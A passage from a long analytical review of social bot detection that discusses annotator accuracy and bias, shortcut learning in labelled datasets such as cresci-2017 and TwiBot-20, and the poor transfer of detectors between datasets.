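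Botometer's makers had already answered such critics in *Botometer 101*, writing that people choose small sets of accounts with many classification errors to dismiss the whole field. The objection is reasonable when a detector is tested on members of Congress, whose staff often run their accounts, but it does not apply to the German and vaccine samples, which Gallwitz and Kreil drew by a fixed rule from everything the detector had flagged.

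Two of Botometer's makers later joined Cresci and colleagues in a more specific reply, published in a journal in September 2025. They object that Gallwitz and Kreil published no labelling criteria and changed them along the way. They say the pair counted accounts that automatically post news headlines as human, and counted suspended accounts as human in one analysis but ignored them in another. They also object that Gallwitz and Kreil call the whole field flawed after testing a single detector.

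The point about definitions is fair, because Botometer's makers count partly automated accounts as bots and Gallwitz and Kreil were mostly looking for malicious impostors. But it changes little, because the samples include accounts that no definition of a bot covers, such as that of a woman who tweeted once to ask for help. Counting all five partly automated accounts in the vaccine sample as bots gives a precision of 4%. In the German sample, counting the six players and a local party branch that reposted from Facebook and Instagram gives 6%.

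Missing accounts are a more serious problem. The 11 that had disappeared were 8% of the vaccine sample, and bots may be more likely than people to disappear. The German sample included only accounts still on Twitter 20 months after the election, so it excluded any bots that Twitter had removed by then. Finding no bots among 109 accounts is also statistically compatible with a share of up to about 2.7% of the 270,572, or some 7,000 accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil's best guess of zero is therefore too confident, though they showed convincingly that most of the flagged accounts were people.

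### Whether a better dataset is possible

Hays and colleagues treat the existing labels as correct because they have nothing better, and they put much of the blame on how researchers collect accounts. They ask dataset creators to document and justify how they sampled and labelled accounts, and they ask platforms to release data with reliable ground truth.

Cresci and colleagues replied in 2023 that better datasets are desirable in theory but unlikely to help much in practice. They note that a comprehensive dataset is possible for some speech-recognition tasks because researchers know in advance which languages to cover. Researchers have no such list for bots. They may not know how many accounts a known botnet has, and other botnets are entirely unknown to them. Botnet operators work to hide their accounts, so nobody can draw a representative sample of bots.

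A platform can more easily draw a random sample of *accounts*, because it has a complete list of them. But labellers would probably mark a well-hidden bot in the sample as human, and the sample would probably include no members of a small botnet. On a platform with 200 million accounts, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of including even one member of a botnet of 1,000. Only a platform could do much better, by searching its private records for connected accounts.

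The two sides disagree less about documentation. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several independent annotators label each account using public criteria based on one definition of a bot. They also prefer scoring how automated an account is to giving it a yes-or-no label, since a score can describe hybrid accounts. These measures would let others see what a label means and check it, though they would not expose hidden botnets.

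Checking also requires that the accounts still exist. Hays and colleagues left out two datasets that survived only as lists of user identifiers, because too much time had passed since the datasets were created. New accounts have been harder to collect since X ended free access for researchers in 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to give researchers data on reasonable request, but Cresci and colleagues describe the resulting programmes as much more limited than the old access.

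Researchers still depend on hand labelling. *Social-Annotate* (Najafi, Uluturk and Varol, 2026) describes a browser extension that adds a labelling form to the pages of 12 platforms, including X, Instagram and TikTok, and saves the account's data with each label. This makes labelling faster and preserves some of what the annotator saw. But the annotator sees only what other visitors to the page can see, and has to decide from that who or what is running the account.

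## How well people recognise bots and trolls

Researchers can test how well annotators judge accounts by showing them accounts whose true nature is already known. Cresci and colleagues did this in their 2017 paper describing the Rome accounts.

The researchers hired workers through CrowdFlower, a website for small paid jobs, and paid them 10 cents for every five accounts. The workers had to be Twitter users, and each could judge at most 100 accounts. At least three workers labelled each of the 4,428 accounts "spambot", "genuine" or "unable to classify", and the majority decided. The researchers mixed in test questions with known answers and kept only workers who got more than 70% of them right. In all, 247 workers from 42 countries gave 13,284 answers, at a cost of $410.

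The experiment included traditional spambots that kept posting job offers, social spambots that imitated ordinary users much more closely, and genuine accounts. After 142 accounts disappeared or went private while it was running, 4,286 remained.

| Type of account | Accounts | Majority was right | Accuracy | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91% | 0.007 |
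| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 24% | 0.186 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 1,267 | 92% | 0.410 |

The workers missed more than three quarters of the social spambots. The test questions covered only easy cases (traditional spambots, genuine accounts, and accounts that were no longer visible), so passing them did not show that a worker could recognise a social spambot.

The average for social spambots also hides a large difference between groups. Workers recognised 51% of the bots that advertised Amazon products but only 8% of the Rome accounts. They also called 8% of the genuine accounts spambots, so their verdicts did not distinguish the Rome accounts from genuine ones.

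Cresci's team had found these bots by comparing the timelines of large groups of accounts, and judged from this that half of the accounts retweeting the candidate were automated. The "correct" answers in this experiment are therefore the researchers' own judgements, though they had much better evidence than the workers, who saw one account at a time. The team recommended that annotators compare accounts too, which would probably have exposed the Rome accounts but wouldn't help with a bot that acts alone.

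### Why agreement is not correctness

Dataset creators often report how far their annotators agreed, as evidence that the labels are good. Fleiss' kappa is a common measure. It compares the share of pairs of answers that match, *P*, with the share expected by chance from the overall mix of answers, *P*ₑ:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so it can be near 0 even when workers usually agree. Cresci and colleagues seem to have misread the kappa of 0.007 for traditional spambots as showing that workers rarely agreed about them, even though the majority was usually right. Suppose each worker independently has an 82% chance of recognising a traditional spambot and otherwise answers "genuine". Two workers then give the same answer 0.82² + 0.18² = 70% of the time, and a majority of three is right 91% of the time, as in the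 experiment. But kappa is 0, because 70% is also the agreement expected by chance when 82% of the answers are "spambot".

Since every account in a group has the same correct answer, kappa mostly measures whether workers misjudged the same accounts. Their mistakes on traditional spambots were scattered, so a majority vote can correct them. The higher kappa for genuine accounts suggests that several workers mistook the same real people for bots, and adding more workers would do little to correct that.

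Majority voting may have made the detection of social spambots worse. A vote improves on a single annotator only when annotators are right more than half the time. If each worker independently recognised 32% of the social spambots, a majority of three would recognise 24%, and a majority of five only 19%. Agreement between workers doesn't show that a label is correct, because all three may mistake a Rome spambot for a genuine account.

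### Five days among adaptive bots

The 2017 workers judged accounts they had never encountered. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied people who had used the same platform as the bots for up to five days.

The platform, DartPost, was an imitation of Twitter built for experiments. It had 305 accounts, 225 for human recruits and 80 for bots. The bots ran four campaigns, including one for a wealth tax and one defending genetically modified food. They had been trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They were rewarded for gaining human followers and shifting their opinions, and penalised when the platform's automatic detector suspended an account, so they had practised evading the detector but not human recognition.

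Only 86 of the 225 recruits took part actively, and only 32 did so every day. Most were men, and 71% of the recruits were between 25 and 34. They were asked to spend at least half an hour a day on the platform and then list any accounts they suspected of being bots. Accurate reports earned a bonus, so the participants were probably more alert than ordinary users. Nobody told them whether their reports were right.

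The participants did not improve. All five reports they made on the first day were wrong, and their accuracy stayed level from the second day to the fifth. The same is plausibly true on real platforms, where users rarely learn whether an account they suspected was a bot.

Pooling the reports worked better than relying on individuals. La Gatta and colleagues weighted each report by the reporter's own F1 and flagged an account when the weights of its reports added up to at least 0.533, the average reporter's F1. This gave a precision of 67%, a recall of 51% and an F1 of 0.582. Flagging every account that anyone had reported gave an F1 of 0.549. The weighted figure is somewhat inflated because the team calculated the weights from the same accounts it used to test the method. To use this method, a platform would first have to measure how accurate each reporter is.

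Accounts with several reports were also more likely to be bots than accounts with one. Of the accounts reported once, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those reported twice and 86% of those reported four times, though only seven accounts had four reports. The main weakness was coverage, as participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots.

The team compared the pooled reports with automatic detectors. BotBuster and RFS classify accounts by features such as posting frequency, and RFS is the detector the bots had practised against. The other two detectors in the table below are language models that were given a few examples before they classified accounts.

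| Method | F1 on the TwiBot-20 benchmark | F1 in the experiment, as released | F1 after training on the experiment's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BotBuster, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.856 | 0.582 | 0.606 |
| RFS, trained on TwiBot-20 | 0.801 | 0.559 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.749 |
| Mistral (24B) | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.703 |
| Pooled human reports | – | 0.582 | – |

Mistral's steady score is misleading, because in the experiment it caught 95% of the bots by labelling nearly every account a bot. A version of RFS trained on caverlee-2011 labelled every account a bot. Its recall was 100% and its precision was 0.513, giving an F1 of 0.678, which is higher than that of the human reports.

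The precision of 0.513 also shows that about half of the scored accounts were bots, although bots were only 80 of the platform's 305 accounts. La Gatta and colleagues write that they assessed the human reports on all 305, but their accuracy figures fit a set of 166, made up of the 80 bots and the 86 active participants. In such a set, the human reports wrongly flagged about 23% of the people. If bots made up 15% of accounts, as Botometer's makers assumed for Twitter, the same error rates would lower the reports' precision from 67% to 28%.

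Training on accounts from the experiment improved all four detectors, especially Llama and RFS. But a platform can't do this before a campaign starts, and it rarely has reliable labels while one is under way. Participants' reports were a partial substitute. When the team retrained detectors each day on the accounts participants had reported, Llama's F1 fell on the second and third days, then rose by 20% on the fourth.

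People and detectors hardly agreed. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, was between 0 and 0.089. La Gatta and colleagues conclude that people and detectors use different evidence and so complement each other. The low agreement doesn't show this, because the detectors were right only about half the time, and a detector that is guessing agrees with anyone only at chance level.

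Combining detectors with human reports gave a modest gain. After retraining, a weighted average of the two reached an F1 of 0.761, against 0.749 for Llama alone. Adding the human reports to the average raised its precision from 83% to 87%. The team reports an F1 of 0.801 for another combination, but this must be a mistake, because F1 always lies between precision and recall, which were 0.741 and 0.746.

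### Suspicion and disagreement

People also judge accounts by their opinions. In *Disagree? You Must be a Bot!*, Wischnewski, Bernemann and colleagues (2021) asked 151 people to decide whether 24 Twitter accounts were humans or social bots. They expected participants to suspect accounts whose opinions differed from their own, particularly ambiguous accounts, but the results supported this only for participants who were more familiar with Twitter. According to the University of Duisburg-Essen (2021), participants who could consult bot-detection software mostly used it to confirm opinions they had already formed.

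In an experiment with 656 people, *Asymmetrical perceptions of partisan political bots* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2020) found that Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for humans, while Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative humans for bots. Conservative profiles were harder to judge in general, so the choice of profiles may explain part of the difference. Schweitzer, Dobson and Waytz found that people are more likely to think a message came from a bot when it contradicts their ideology. *Not our kind of crowd!* (2025) also attributed systematic errors about Twitter bots to partisan leanings.

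The annotators' politics can therefore affect a dataset's labels. If most annotators were Democrats, they would tend to label real conservatives as bots, and a majority vote would not correct the error. If most were Republicans, they would tend to label conservative bots as human. None of the datasets described above is known to have had annotators balanced by party.

Some evidence supports Gallwitz and Kreil's warning about annotators who overestimate how common bots are. In *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, Yan, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked people to estimate the share of social media accounts that are bots. The average estimate was 31.9%. It rose to 37.8% after participants tried to tell bots from humans in 20 profiles without being told the answers. The study had no control group, so some of the increase may be due to being asked twice.

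A difference of this size can change a label. Suppose an account posts in a way that is twice as common among bots as among humans. By Bayes' rule, an annotator who believes 15% of accounts are bots should estimate a 26% chance that this one is a bot and label it "human". An annotator who believes 37.8% are bots should estimate a 55% chance and label it "bot".

Participants' confidence before the task explained less than 1% of the variation in their accuracy, and those whose confidence rose most during the task did slightly worse than the others. Dataset creators therefore gain little by asking annotators how confident they are in their ability.

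Platform staff have seen the same bias. In a 2021 article by Twitter, Yoel Roth described checking suspected accounts one by one to see how many were automated, fake or part of a Russian campaign, and said "the number was zero." Roth thought it dangerous to assume that anyone with a different opinion belongs to a misinformation campaign, because that denies the humanity of real people.

### Training people to spot trolls

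To recognise a troll account, people have to judge whether the person running it is who they claim to be, because there is no automation to notice. Recognising an AI-generated tweet, face or video is a different skill, because a genuine user can post one. The Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University made the *Spot the Troll Quiz* to teach people to recognise trolls. It shows eight social media profiles, some genuine and some created by Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran troll accounts aimed at Americans. After each guess, it explains the signs, such as extreme content, attractive young faces and a lack of personal detail.

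In *The Spot the Troll Quiz game increases accuracy*, Lees, Banas and colleagues (2023) tested the quiz on 2,847 Americans. They randomly assigned people to take it or to play the video game *Snake* for at least seven minutes. Everyone then judged whether eight Twitter accounts that were not in the quiz were real or trolls. Four belonged to real people who had given permission, and four were trolls that Twitter had attributed to Russia, Iran or Venezuela. "Not sure" counted as a wrong answer.

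The *Snake* players got 3.82 of the eight right and the quiz takers 4.25. For comparison, someone who guessed "real" or "troll" by tossing a coin would get four right on average. The improvement came entirely from the trolls:

| | *Snake* players | Quiz takers |
|---|---|---|
| Trolls recognised | 49% | 66% |
| Real accounts recognised | 46% | 40% |
| Real accounts called trolls | 38% | 49% |
| Share of "troll" verdicts that were right | 57% | 57% |

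The last two rows follow from the team's measure of "discernment", the number of trolls recognised minus the number of real accounts called trolls. Discernment rose from 0.47 to 0.67, so Lees and colleagues are right that the quiz improved people's judgement a little. But its larger effect was to make people more likely to answer "troll". The number of trolls they caught and the number of real people they accused rose by nearly the same proportion, so a "troll" verdict from a trained person was no more reliable than one from an untrained person.

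Half of the accounts in the test were trolls, a much higher share than people normally meet. If trolls made up 1% of accounts, about 1 in 75 of the accounts that a quiz taker called trolls would be one. This matters less for a quiz meant to make people cautious about what they share than for training annotators the same way, since a dataset creator could easily mistake a greater readiness to call accounts trolls for greater skill. The quiz may make people more cautious. Among 505 Twitter users who posted their scores, retweeting fell by about 26% in the following weeks.

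Researchers have not found a reliable way to select good judges by background. Older people were less accurate in Lees and colleagues' experiment and in the 2023 study by Yan's team. In La Gatta and colleagues' experiment, however, the 25 participants aged 35 or over had an F1 of 0.570, against 0.344 for younger participants. Participants without a master's degree scored 0.542, against 0.068 for those with one, but only 14 people had no master's degree. If the scores are averages over individuals, the education results conflict with the gender results, because they imply an overall average of 0.15 for the same 86 people, while the gender results imply 0.45.

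### Whom the public suspects

Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, used Botometer's logs from September 2020 to June 2023 to study the accounts that people chose to check, whereas in experiments someone else chooses the accounts. Elmas works at the Indiana University observatory that runs Botometer. After Elmas removed bulk users and requests that came at machine speed, the logs contained about 1.18 million checks of 834,749 accounts.

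The checked accounts had a median age of 1,418 days, about twice that of a sample of active Twitter accounts, and a median of 591 followers, compared with 154 in the sample. Only 9.6% had a name generated automatically by Twitter, compared with 8.8% of the active accounts. The checked accounts therefore did not fit the popular image of a bot as a new account with few followers and a name ending in random digits.

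Subject matter made more difference. Accounts that posted about politics, cryptocurrency or their own products were much more common among those checked with Botometer. Fans of Korean pop music, who often post in large volumes under pseudonyms, were rare. People may be reacting more to what an account promotes than to how automated it looks, which would fit the experiments on political bias. Or Botometer's users may seldom have come across K-pop accounts. About 62% of the checked accounts tweeted mainly in English, while 34% of all tweets were in English.

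More than 85% of the accounts were checked only once, but Elmas counted 1,859 spikes in which five or more users checked the same account on one day. In the largest, 217 users checked Elon Musk's account on 5 August 2022, while his countersuit over Twitter's bots was in the news.

Botometer gave only 16.5% of the checked accounts a score of 0.8 or more, its conventional range for likely bots, and gave 31.5% a score of 0.2 or less. People may check an account because they are unsure or curious, so these figures don't measure how often the public is wrong. Accounts that had attracted a spike scored higher, with 28.3% at 0.8 or above. By August 2026, X had suspended 22.3% of the accounts with a spike, compared with an estimated 12.9% of all checked accounts.

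Elmas concludes that public suspicion follows meaningful signs of automation, but the evidence supports a weaker claim, because neither a high Botometer score nor a suspension proves that software runs an account. Suspicion from several people seems to be better evidence than suspicion from one, which agrees with the repeated reports in La Gatta and colleagues' experiment. But several people can be wrong for the same reason, especially about politics. Public accusations are probably worse evidence than private checks, since Assenmacher and colleagues found that people increasingly use the word "bot" to discredit opponents.

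Some users also told Botometer what they thought an account was and why. Elmas had a language model sort 5,710 of these responses. Of those who answered "human", 88% cited identity, typically saying that the account was their own or belonged to someone they knew. Annotators don't have this knowledge. Of those who answered "bot", 15% mentioned the rate of posting and 13% mentioned political content, which is not evidence of automation. Users who thought an account was partly automated often mentioned coordination with other accounts, which a label based on one profile can't reflect.

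### What the errors do to a training set

Suppose a team collects 1,000 accounts, of which 700 are human, 200 are traditional bots and 100 are social bots. It hires workers who are as accurate as those in the 2017 experiment, so they correctly label 92% of the humans, 91% of the traditional bots and 24% of the social bots.

| What the account is | Accounts | Labelled "bot" | Labelled "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
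| Human | 700 | 56 | 644 |
| Traditional bot | 200 | 182 | 18 |
| Social bot | 100 | 24 | 76 |
| Total | 1,000 | 262 | 738 |

A classifier that copied these labels perfectly, even on accounts the team held back for testing, would have a measured accuracy of 100%. Against the ground truth, its precision would be 79% (206 of 262) and its recall 69% (206 of 300). It would miss 76 of the 100 social bots.

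The total of 262 accounts labelled "bot" is also fairly close to the true number of 300, because the 56 humans labelled "bot" partly make up for the 94 bots labelled "human". If operators then replaced half of the traditional bots with social bots, the workers would label only 195 accounts "bot". The team would report that bots had become about a quarter less common, although there would still be 300.

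A real classifier learns patterns from the labels instead of copying each one, which corrects some of the errors. The 18 traditional bots labelled "human" look much like the 182 labelled "bot", so the classifier will probably call them bots too. Its builders, testing it against the same labels, would then count those 18 correct answers as mistakes.

Most of the labels on social bots are wrong, so the classifier learns that such accounts are human. If the test includes 100 social bots and the classifier calls them all human, the test will record only 24 mistakes, one for each bot that the workers recognised.

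## What classifiers learn from labelled datasets

A classifier can learn the wrong thing from a dataset even if every label is correct. Training favours any pattern that separates the accounts labelled "bot" from those labelled "human", including patterns that exist only because of how researchers found the accounts. Relying on such patterns is called shortcut learning. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a study of internet traffic classifiers, describes shortcuts as spurious correlations that a model relies on instead of meaningful features.

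The problem is common in machine learning. In one collection of skin images, about half of the pictures of harmless growths contain colourful patches. According to *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), neural networks trained on this collection rely on the patches and so do poorly on new images. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of film reviews, where the name "Spielberg" predicts a favourable review although it expresses no opinion.

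A decision tree can learn how a dataset was collected instead of how bots behave. Suppose a dataset contains 500 bots and 500 humans, and the researchers found the humans by searching for a particular word. Splitting the accounts by whether they tweet more than 50 times a day puts 70% of the bots on one side and 70% of the humans on the other, which lowers the Gini impurity from 0.5 to 0.42. Splitting them by whether they have ever used the word sorts 98% of each group correctly and lowers the impurity to 0.04. The program picks the word because that split lowers the impurity more, regardless of why it works. Cross-validation won't reveal the problem, since the held-out humans came from the same search.

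### One question is often enough

Hays and colleagues noticed the problem by accident. According to Walsh's *Study finds bot detection software isn't as accurate as it seems*, they wanted to study the spread of harmful information and needed to separate people from bots. They ran an off-the-shelf model on a Twitter dataset from Indiana University and immediately got 99% accuracy. They assumed they had made a mistake, but they got a similar result on another dataset.

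They then trained very small decision trees on 11 public datasets that several peer-reviewed papers had used. They limited each tree to four questions per account and to the types of feature used by the best published detector for that dataset. The table shows eight of the results. The last column gives the accuracy of assigning every account the more common label.

| Dataset | Most questions per account | Accuracy of the small tree | Best published accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the more common label |
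|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 76% |
| midterm-2018 | 1 | 97% | 98% | 84% |
| TwiBot-20 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 56% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 54% |
| cresci-2015 | 3 | 98% | 99% | 63% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 57% |
| yang-2013 | 4 | 96% | 99% | 91% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 51% |

In the cresci-2017 dataset, checking whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake" distinguishes bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The human accounts all came from a project on natural disasters, which had found them through that word. The bots advertised products, promoted a politician or followed people for money, so they had little reason to mention earthquakes. The best published detector for this dataset is a neural network that takes tweets as input, so it could have used the word too.

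On TwiBot-20, the rule classifies an account as human if it has Twitter's verified badge and as a bot if it doesn't. Feng and colleagues labelled every verified account "human", so the rule is always right about accounts with a badge. It is wrong only about humans without one, who make up about 40% of the humans in the dataset. On Twitter as a whole, where very few people had a badge, the same rule would have classified nearly everyone as a bot.

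Account creation date is an important feature for classifying accounts in caverlee-2011. Few of the spammers that the decoy accounts caught had joined more than a month before the collection began. Hays and colleagues suggest that Twitter was suspending spammers quickly, so the ones still active were new. But a cut-off date from 2010 puts every account created since then on the spammers' side.

The largest gap, on rtbust-2019, may have a similar explanation. Accounts in that dataset were labelled as bots because of suspicious timing in their retweets, and the best published detector uses the time between retweets, data the small tree didn't have.

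A simple rule can also reflect a real difference between bots and people. Walsh reports that for many of the datasets, checking something as simple as whether an account had ever liked a tweet was about as accurate as using complex models. Spambot operators may well have had no reason to like tweets, but the difference would disappear as soon as they had one. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) draws the same distinction for detectors of AI-generated text. It separates traces of how a dataset was made, which are always spurious, from differences in style, which are genuine evidence but can reverse in another setting. It also tests how well a simple model performs using 27 surface features, such as sentence length and punctuation, and none of the words.

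Shortcuts can also distort research that uses a bot detector only to clean its data. Hays and colleagues warn that a study may discard people because they have liked too few tweets or joined at the wrong time. If either trait is related to the study's topic, the results will be biased. For example, a study of how newcomers discuss an election could lose many of the newcomers.

### Testing on other people's datasets

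If small trees do well because bots really are easy to recognise, a classifier trained on one dataset should also work on others. Hays and colleagues tested this with random forests of 100 trees, using four features that nearly all the datasets record: how many accounts a user follows, how many followers the user has, how many tweets the user has sent, and how many Twitter lists include the user.

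Random forests trained on one dataset and tested on another usually did no better than guessing. Some did much worse, which can happen when a pattern reverses. If bots tweet constantly and humans rarely in one dataset, but the opposite is true in another, a classifier that has learned the first pattern will get most of the second dataset wrong.

They also trained classifiers on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. The table shows balanced accuracy, where random guessing would score 0.5.

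| Dataset left out | On the datasets used for training | On the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| gilani-2017 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| rtbust-2019 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| TwiBot-20 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| feedback-2019 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| stock-2018 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| caverlee-2011 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| yang-2013 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| midterm-2018 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| cresci-2015 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| cresci-2017 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The result for gilani-2017 means that the forest caught only about one bot in seven. The 0.62 for yang-2013 is higher, but the accuracy and F1 on that dataset imply that the forest caught nearly all the bots and also flagged about three quarters of the genuine accounts.

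The last three datasets are exceptions, which Hays and colleagues attribute to shared data or similar collection methods. The explanation is convincing for the two Cresci datasets. All 3,351 bots in cresci-2015 are bought followers that also appear in cresci-2017, so the forest had already trained on every bot it was tested on. Conversely, about 40% of the bots in cresci-2017 also appear in cresci-2015 or yang-2013.

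Midterm-2018 came from the makers of Botometer, not from Cresci's group, although the team says that the same research group collected it and the Cresci datasets in similar ways. Its bots may therefore have been easy to recognise. A single question was enough to classify 97% of its accounts correctly.

Botometer trains a separate random forest for each type of bot, which works best if datasets of the same type contain similar accounts. Hays and colleagues tested this by training small decision trees to tell which dataset an account of a given type came from. With seven datasets of spammers, guessing would be right about 14% of the time, but the tree had a balanced accuracy of 75%. For example, the Rome accounts tweeted in Italian, and most of the accounts that advertised pornographic sites had liked several tweets, unlike other spammers. For human accounts from six datasets, balanced accuracy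 was 43%, compared with 17% for guessing, so humans also differ between datasets, though apparently less than bots do.

### Leaving out one botnet

Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues had already run a similar test in *LOBO* (2018), leaving out one group of bots at a time. They collected over 1.5 million bot accounts in more than 20 groups, including 357,000 accounts that tweeted only quotations from Star Wars novels. They also gathered over a million presumed humans by starting with one real user and adding the accounts that user followed, then the accounts those followed, up to four steps away. A classifier trained and tested on a mixture of all the groups was almost 98% accurate.

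For the main experiment, the researchers took 500 accounts from each of the larger bot groups, so that the biggest botnets wouldn't dominate, and added an equal number of human accounts. They removed one group, trained the classifier on the rest and counted how many of the missing group's accounts it caught. They repeated this 100 times for each group. On average, the classifier caught 58% of the missing group's accounts, with rates ranging from 98% for one group to 0.7% for another. The paper describes the group at 0.7% as retweeters of an Italian politician, but its size and name match a group that promoted a phone app called Talnts.

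They then added a few accounts from the missing group to the training data. The table shows the share of the group's remaining accounts that the classifier caught.

| Group | No examples | 8 examples | 32 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App promoters | 1% | 72% | 95% | 98% |
| Star Wars bots | 59% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Older spambots that posted malicious links | 2% | 11% | 49% | 82% |
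| Bots caught by decoy accounts | 80% | 80% | 81% | 84% |
| Average of 13 groups | 58% | 75% | 83% | 92% |

Accounts in the same botnet resemble one another, so a supervised classifier is good at finding the rest of a known botnet, often from only a few labelled examples. It is much less reliable at finding a new botnet, and its accuracy on known botnets is a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones.

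### Four detectors and 20 datasets

Hays's team used only four features and Echeverría's team only 30, so a detector with more information might transfer better. *Evaluation of social bot detection models* (Torusdağ, Kutlu and Selçuk, 2022) compared four published detectors, including Botometer, using 20 datasets.

Two of the other detectors judge accounts by profile features. They were 92% to 99% accurate on the kinds of data their makers had used, but 24% to 88% accurate when Torusdağ's team trained them on those datasets and tested them on different ones. The 24% came from a test that combined bots declared by their owners with accounts that Botometer's users had reported as misjudged. One of the two detectors used so few features that it could distinguish only 120 kinds of account among the 14,368 accounts in cresci-2017.

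The team couldn't run Botometer, because its code wasn't public and many of the accounts no longer existed. The team instead used results that Botometer's makers had published for version 3, which they had trained on each of seven combinations of datasets and tested on the other six. Botometer had the highest AUC of the three detectors in 30 of the 42 tests, which suggests that its 1,000 or more features help. But its AUC ranged from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 1.00.

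Botometer's best results depended heavily on which human accounts were in the test. Its average AUC was 0.93 in the 12 tests where all the human accounts were verified, and 0.65 in the other 30. In the test with a perfect score, the human accounts in the training data also came from the same collection of verified accounts. Botometer was apparently very good at separating bots from celebrities and organisations, and much worse at separating them from ordinary users.

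### The reply to Hays and colleagues

Cresci and colleagues' main technical objection is feature leakage, which means training a model on information it wouldn't have when judging new accounts. They argue that Hays's team knew which keyword had been used to collect the human accounts in cresci-2017 and exploited it.

Hays and colleagues describe the order of events differently. They gave the program all the words in the tweets, it selected "earthquake", and they found out why by looking at the accounts. Any text-based detector trained on cresci-2017 is given the same word, so the leak is in the dataset. Cresci and colleagues accept that the trees show some bias in the datasets, but they are right that finding a shortcut doesn't prove that published detectors use it. A neural network that scores 100% on cresci-2017 may have learned something better than this shortcut, and only a test on other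 accounts can show whether it has.

They also call it unfair to compare the small trees with published detectors, because each tree is tailored to one dataset and would probably fail on others. The objection doesn't matter here, because Hays's team explicitly did not recommend the trees as detectors. The team used them to measure how little a classifier has to learn to do well on each dataset.

Another objection, from Cresci and colleagues, is that peculiar traits are inevitable because one operator creates all the accounts in a botnet, whereas Hays's team blames the collection and labelling. Echeverría's results support Cresci's explanation for bots. But it can't explain the two clearest shortcuts, the word "earthquake" and the verified badge, because those are traits of the human accounts.

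The reply is also right that Hays's team tested only supervised classifiers and so cannot draw conclusions about all bot detectors. Methods that compare accounts with each other don't learn from labels, so they can't pick up this kind of shortcut, but they can still perform poorly on other sets of accounts. Torusdağ's team tested one such method, developed by Cresci's group, and confirmed its F1 of 0.95 on one set of accounts, but the F1 was only 0.45 and 0.31 on two other combinations of much the same datasets.

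Cresci and colleagues also criticise the age of the datasets, which date from 2011 to 2020, and wonder how useful it is to study accounts that are about ten years old. This is a fair criticism of any estimate of how well detectors work today, but it applies equally to the detectors that researchers still train on these datasets.

Finally, they object that generalisation failures were already known, citing Echeverría's experiment among others. Hays's team had also cited that experiment and said that their own tests built on it. The team's main new contribution was to connect the failures to particular shortcuts that anyone can check.

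Supervised detectors depend heavily on their training data and struggle with bots unlike those in it, a central finding that both sides accept. The claim that better data collection would fix the problem is less certain, partly because nobody knows how to sample hidden botnets.

A later experiment also suggests that differences in how researchers collected and labelled accounts aren't the only reason detectors transfer poorly. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided a single dataset, MGTAB, into ten communities of closely connected accounts. Supervised detectors that use the connections between accounts transferred poorly from one community to another, even though all ten came from the same dataset.

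### Results from 2026

Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained detectors on 13 older datasets and tested them on two newer ones, TwiBot-20 and fox8-23. The fox8-23 dataset contains malicious bots that use language models. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for bots and humans.

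| Method | Macro F1 on TwiBot-20 | Macro F1 on fox8-23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, profile features | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| AdaBoost, profile features | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Neural network, profile features | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| RoBERTa, a language model trained on the accounts' posts | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, prompted without training | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted without training | 0.39 | 0.57 |

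None of these methods did well on both datasets. When Qiao's team trained the neural network five times from different random starting points, its macro F1 on fox8-23 had a standard deviation of 0.22. Detectors that use connections between accounts varied almost as much when the team trained them on cresci-2015 and tested them on TwiBot-20, where their average accuracy was between 56% and 70%. Several patterns can fit the training data equally well, and chance seems to decide which one a network learns, so researchers can't tell from the training data which version will work elsewhere.

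A method that the team designed to transfer between datasets did better, with an accuracy of 80% on TwiBot-20 and 96% on fox8-23. But Hays's team got 82% on TwiBot-20 just by checking for the verified badge. Although the comparison favours the badge, because Hays's team found that rule in TwiBot-20 itself, it still shows that a good score on this dataset is weak evidence that a detector works.

The five-day experiment by La Gatta and colleagues also tested how well detectors transfer to new data. BotBuster had been the best detector on all three benchmarks they used (TwiBot-20, cresci-2017 and caverlee-2011), but its F1 in the experiment was about a third lower than on TwiBot-20.

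Many studies still use only one dataset. Veit and Lones compared six language models on TwiBot-22 alone and listed this limitation in their study. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, found that researchers have concentrated on detection algorithms and somewhat neglected datasets.

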